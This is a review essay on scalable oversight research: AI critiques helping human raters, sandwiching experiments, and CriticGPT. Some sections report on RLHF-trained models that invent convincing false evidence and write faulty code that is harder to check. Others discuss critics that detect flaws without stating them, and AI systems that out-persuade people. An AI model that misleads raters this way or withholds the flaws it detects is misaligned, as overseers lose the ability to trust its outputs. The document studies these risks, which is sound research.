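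Shi and colleagues recommend piloting the whole process and checking each condition separately for missing ratings and misread answers, after such problems distorted their own comparisons. Both groups should also use the same answer form and give the same number of ratings per text.

A cheaper version would have each rater spend two weeks with critiques and two weeks without, in random order. It could detect the same five-point gain with about 57 raters in total if critiques helped everyone equally, but would need more if they did not. Raters who started with critiques might learn what to look for and still use that knowledge in the weeks without them, which would make the critiques seem less useful than they were. Raters would also have only two weeks to start trusting the critiques too much.

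## What do the results show about supervising systems more capable than the rater?

In most of the trials so far, a careful rater with enough time could have judged the text without help. Anyone who read the whole passage about Andrew Birkin, for example, would have learned that he never moves into a silver bus. A system more capable than the rater could write a proof or a research plan with flaws that the rater would miss after any amount of reading. The case for using critiques there depends on four premises:

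1. As models improve, critics get better at finding flaws at least as fast as answers become harder to fault.
2. A person can judge a critique of an answer that the same person could not judge directly.
3. The critic puts into words the flaws it can detect.
4. Training has not taught the critic to win raters over regardless of the truth.

All four have to hold. Even a critic that finds every flaw doesn't help a rater who cannot follow its critiques. Critiques that are easy to follow do harm if the critic produces them only because raters like them.

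### Do critics keep up with the answers?

Saunders and colleagues tested the first premise in 2022 with five models of increasing capability. Each model wrote summaries and then critiqued them, and people judged whether the critiques were helpful. A better model's summaries are harder to critique because they have fewer and subtler flaws. The share of summaries in which raters found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best. The best models still wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than the weakest models did, even when the researchers counted only summaries in which a rater had found a flaw.

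An invented example shows why the critic has to improve along with the writer:

share of summaries with a missed flaw = share with a flaw × share of those that the critic misses

Suppose 80% of a weak model's summaries have a flaw and the critic misses half of them, so 40% of all summaries have a missed flaw. If only 60% of a stronger model's summaries have a flaw and the critic still misses half, the share with a missed flaw falls to 30%. But if the stronger model's flaws are subtler and the critic misses 70% of them, the share rises to 42%, and raters are worse off than with the weak model.

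People decided what counted as a flaw and which critiques were helpful, so a flaw that nobody recognised could not count against the critic. This limitation matters a great deal for stronger systems. To get round it, Saunders and colleagues also used four tasks that a program could mark: adding six-digit numbers, alphabetising words, answering reading-comprehension questions, and solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The results were broadly similar but less consistent. They saw no strong reason to think that the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would persist if reinforcement learning were used to train both answering and critiquing.

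Critics have improved greatly since then. In King and Worthington's comparison, AI reviews of scholarly papers beat those by well-paid experts. McAleese and colleagues found that larger critics missed fewer planted bugs in code, and that training a model specifically to write critiques also helped a lot. By a rough extrapolation, a larger model without that training would have needed about 30 times as much computing power to do as well. But both studies kept the difficulty of the texts fixed, so they don't show that critics are keeping up with the models whose work they judge.

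### Can people judge critiques of answers they cannot judge?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the second premise with 32 graduates, most of them full-time annotators. They chose exam questions that two versions of the Qwen2.5 model answered better than the participants. Some were the last two multiple-choice questions from Chinese high-school mathematics exams, and others came from a reading test for university students of English.

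People first answered the questions alone. At the next level, they answered after seeing two of the model's answers, with the working. At the following level, they also saw two of the model's critiques of those answers, and at the last level, two critiques of the critiques. These critiques were longer than the ones in OpenAI's summary experiment. Each compared two answers and ended by choosing one of the exam's options.

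| | Mathematics, larger model | Mathematics, smaller model | English, larger model | English, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| People, with two answers | 68.8% | 53.1% | 67.2% | 59.4% |
| People, with critiques too | 70.3% | 56.3% | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| People, with critiques of critiques too | 65.6% | 54.7% | 71.9% | 64.1% |
| Model's answers | 63.3% | 46.1% | 65.6% | 52.3% |
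| Model's critiques | 61.7% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 61.7% |
| Model's critiques of critiques | 64.1% | 50.8% | 68.0% | 64.8% |

The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per test, so one question would be worth 1.6 points and the standard error of a figure near 65% would be about 6 points. In mathematics with the larger model, people scored 5.5, 8.6 and 1.6 points higher than the material they had just read at the three levels. Chance could explain any of these differences. The whole table is more convincing, because people scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by about 4 points on average. However, the comparisons share questions and annotators, so they are not independent.

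Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Across the four columns, people shown two answers were right 159 times out of 256. With critiques they were right 165 times, and with critiques of critiques, 164 times. Six more correct answers could easily be luck. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people can judge work they could not have produced, but gives little evidence that critiques help them do so. People did feel more confident. In mathematics with the larger model, their average confidence rose from 2.2 out of 5 when they worked alone to 3.6 when they had the critiques.

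The researchers also dropped every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. Supervision is most needed on the questions a model always gets wrong, and a person who sees two wrong answers has much less to go on than one who sees a right answer beside a wrong one. When the researchers had models do the judging, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached the right answer on hard questions 55.5% of the time after comparing a right answer with a wrong one, but only 1.1% of the time after comparing two wrong ones. That model is small and dated, but a stronger critic could still fail in the same way whenever it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answers.

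Extra levels of critique looked more useful when the annotators judged one another's work on five easier tests. Critiques of critiques were 1.6 to 8.8 points more accurate than a majority vote among plain answers that took about the same effort, but only 0 to 4 points more accurate than a vote among first-level critiques. However, the annotators had similar abilities, so this tested how well people supervise their equals.

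For some questions, judging a critique may be no easier than judging the answer. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change. Judging the answer may require settling a hard economic question, which may itself depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. A critique that disputes one of those predictions leaves the rater with a problem about as hard as the original one.

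### Does the critic report the flaws it can detect?

A model may be able to detect that an answer is flawed without stating the flaw. To look for this gap, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries for the same question, then chose between them in two ways. In the first, which measured detection, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate. In the second, which measured the ability to state flaws, the same model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw. People then rated the summaries kept by each method. If they rate those kept by detection higher, the model is apparently detecting some flaws that its critiques leave out.

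One of the researchers' measures was how often people preferred the chosen summary to the first one the model had written, with a tie counting as half a win. Choosing at random would score 50%. Even a perfect chooser could score only 75%, because half the time the first summary is already the better one:

½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾

On summaries, detection did better than critiques, and the gap stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Detection also did better on the logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On most of the tasks that a program could mark, the gap may have narrowed as the models grew. The researchers concluded that the gap depends on the task, and they expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

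A gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised the writing style of certain contractors and learned that their summaries tended to have flaws, so it could have guessed correctly without identifying a specific one. The method also slightly favours critiques, because the model can raise a doubtful objection and a person will reject it if it is wrong. For summaries, people's ratings served as the ground truth, so any flaws the raters missed were missing from it too.

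The 2022 critic learned only by imitating people, so weak training may explain part of the gap. CriticGPT's training rewarded it for catching planted bugs, which should encourage a model to state what it detects. But the number of bugs a critic catches does not measure how many more it detected and left out.

If the gap persists in stronger systems, developers could show raters the model's estimate that something is wrong. This would be nearly the opposite of what helped Google DeepMind's new raters most, which was seeing evidence without a verdict. A rater who saw only a warning would have no evidence to check and could only trust the warning or ignore it.

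### Can training make a critic persuasive but wrong?

A critic that learns from raters' approval has the same incentive to seem right as any other model trained that way.

In a 2024 study of RLHF, Wen and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested critiques of critiques, tried to measure the effect on answers. They gave 35 freelance readers three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. The readers saw the model's choice and its argument before deciding. A separate group of ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right.

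| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model invented evidence that readers found more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests that people wrote.

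The review on ICLR Blogposts called these results into question. The reviewers found that the training code had cut the stories short and that the reward model never received them at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

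*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their design. They argue that shortened texts are common in training software, and that they kept the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. The second point has some merit for supervising stronger systems, because those raters would also be unable to check much. But this model usually could not work out the right answer, as a stronger system often could, so training could improve little except its arguments. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does, but they are better evidence that people accept more wrong answers once a model has learned to argue well, however it learned.

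Current models can be persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations with members of the public about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In another experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

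Unlike the people in that experiment, raters of summaries have a source to check, and nobody has instructed the critic to change their political opinions. But the length of the AI's replies is still relevant to the design of critiques. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. They attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could produce quickly. If the same is true of critics, a short critique that names one flaw should be safer than a long review full of claims that nobody has time to check, though a rater could still believe a short critique that is false.

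McAleese and colleagues used another safeguard when they trained CriticGPT on contractors' ratings. For most of the training data, the contractor who ranked the critiques had planted a bug in the program and checked that an existing critic at least sometimes missed it. The contractor could therefore see which critiques had caught the bug and depended less on how convincing they sounded. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests. CriticGPT also produced fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than ChatGPT, so in this case training on human ratings made the critic more accurate.

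The safeguard depends on people being able to plant flaws like those the model makes. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs were quite different from the model's natural errors. The difference could grow as models begin to make mistakes that no contractor would think of.

### Testing with people who know less than the model

Researchers cannot yet run an experiment in which people supervise a system more capable than every expert and someone then checks the result. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a substitute called sandwiching, which uses a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the result at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a stronger system, but the experts can still check the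 result.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. Their participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to answer each of these. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts.

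| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. The participants worked out ways to question the chatbot. Some asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them too early. Others restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. In the story task, they asked for quotes and searched the text for them. Raters given a fixed list of critiques could use only the last of these methods.

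The group was overconfident, however. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, its pooled answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right, leaving about 16 mistakes. If a system were more capable than every expert, there would be no answer key to reveal such mistakes, and people would have to decide from their own confidence when to stop checking.

Bowman and colleagues list several reasons not to extend their results to more capable systems. Participants saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked. People supervising more capable systems would not get that feedback. The researchers also left out two people, the best participant in each group of five, because both did better alone than the model did. The design requires a model more capable than the participants, but this exclusion may have removed the people whom help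 would have benefited least. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model had probably received some training on the task.

Later researchers have applied the design to tasks without answer keys. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses it with people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a stronger model. It measures success by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve.

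OpenAI's planted-flaw check in 2022 resembles a small sandwiching experiment, with the contractor who planted the flaw as the expert. But the contractor had the same skills as the raters and knew more only about where the flaw was, so the check tested whether critiques help people find flaws they can recognise. A full sandwiching experiment on critiques would need raters who could not recognise the flaw even when looking at it, such as people without medical training reading an answer about drug interactions.

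Even that would cover only part of the problem, because experts can score a non-expert's mistakes but could miss errors made by a system more capable than they are. Sandwiching can show that a method fails, or that it helps people who lack knowledge or time, but not that it would still work when nobody can score the results.

### From an easy task to a harder one

The former colleague of the OpenAI team who wrote a forum post about its 2022 results saw them as an encouraging first step. This writer thought that critiques had helped people a little with realistic text and that a much clearer success would probably come soon, but that the experiment had not yet shown the approach would work in practice. Saunders and colleagues called their results a proof of concept, but warned that gains on an easy task might not carry over to a hard one.

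An easy task could make critiques look less useful than they are, because raters who can already do the work have less to gain from help. It could also make critiques look more useful than they are, because raters can check each one against a short passage, which would become difficult with a more capable system. The second effect is the greater worry, because even if critiques could help more on hard tasks, raters would benefit little if they could not tell which critiques were true.

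In 2024, McAleese and colleagues ran a trial on a harder task, critiquing code. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote critiques about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, but with fewer false or trivial complaints. They deleted comments more often than they added any, so CriticGPT had found most of the problems in the final critiques.

The researchers could also make the critic more cautious without human help. They had it generate many candidate critiques and picked one by weighing its predicted rating against the number of problems it raised. At every setting, reducing false bugs meant missing some real ones. Programmers working with the critic achieved a better balance than the critic alone did at any setting, so people still contributed even though the critic caught far more planted bugs than they did.

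How far this applies to more capable systems depends on why the programmers missed so much when they worked alone. After looking at the programmers' critiques, McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that they contained too few comments. The second was gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a code library, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs. If that is right, the critic mostly made up for a lack of thoroughness. Raters will find it harder to filter out false comments when they also lack the knowledge to recognize them. Shi and colleagues found that people with a model's help already corrected fewer of its mistakes than people without it.

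CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with programming. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The fourfold difference reflects both the critic's choice of which answers to flag and any influence its critiques had on the contractors. Still, it suggests that critics can direct people to flaws in ordinary long answers that a first rater missed.

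McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the two. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They explain that this assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases from the ratings but add consistent biases of their own.
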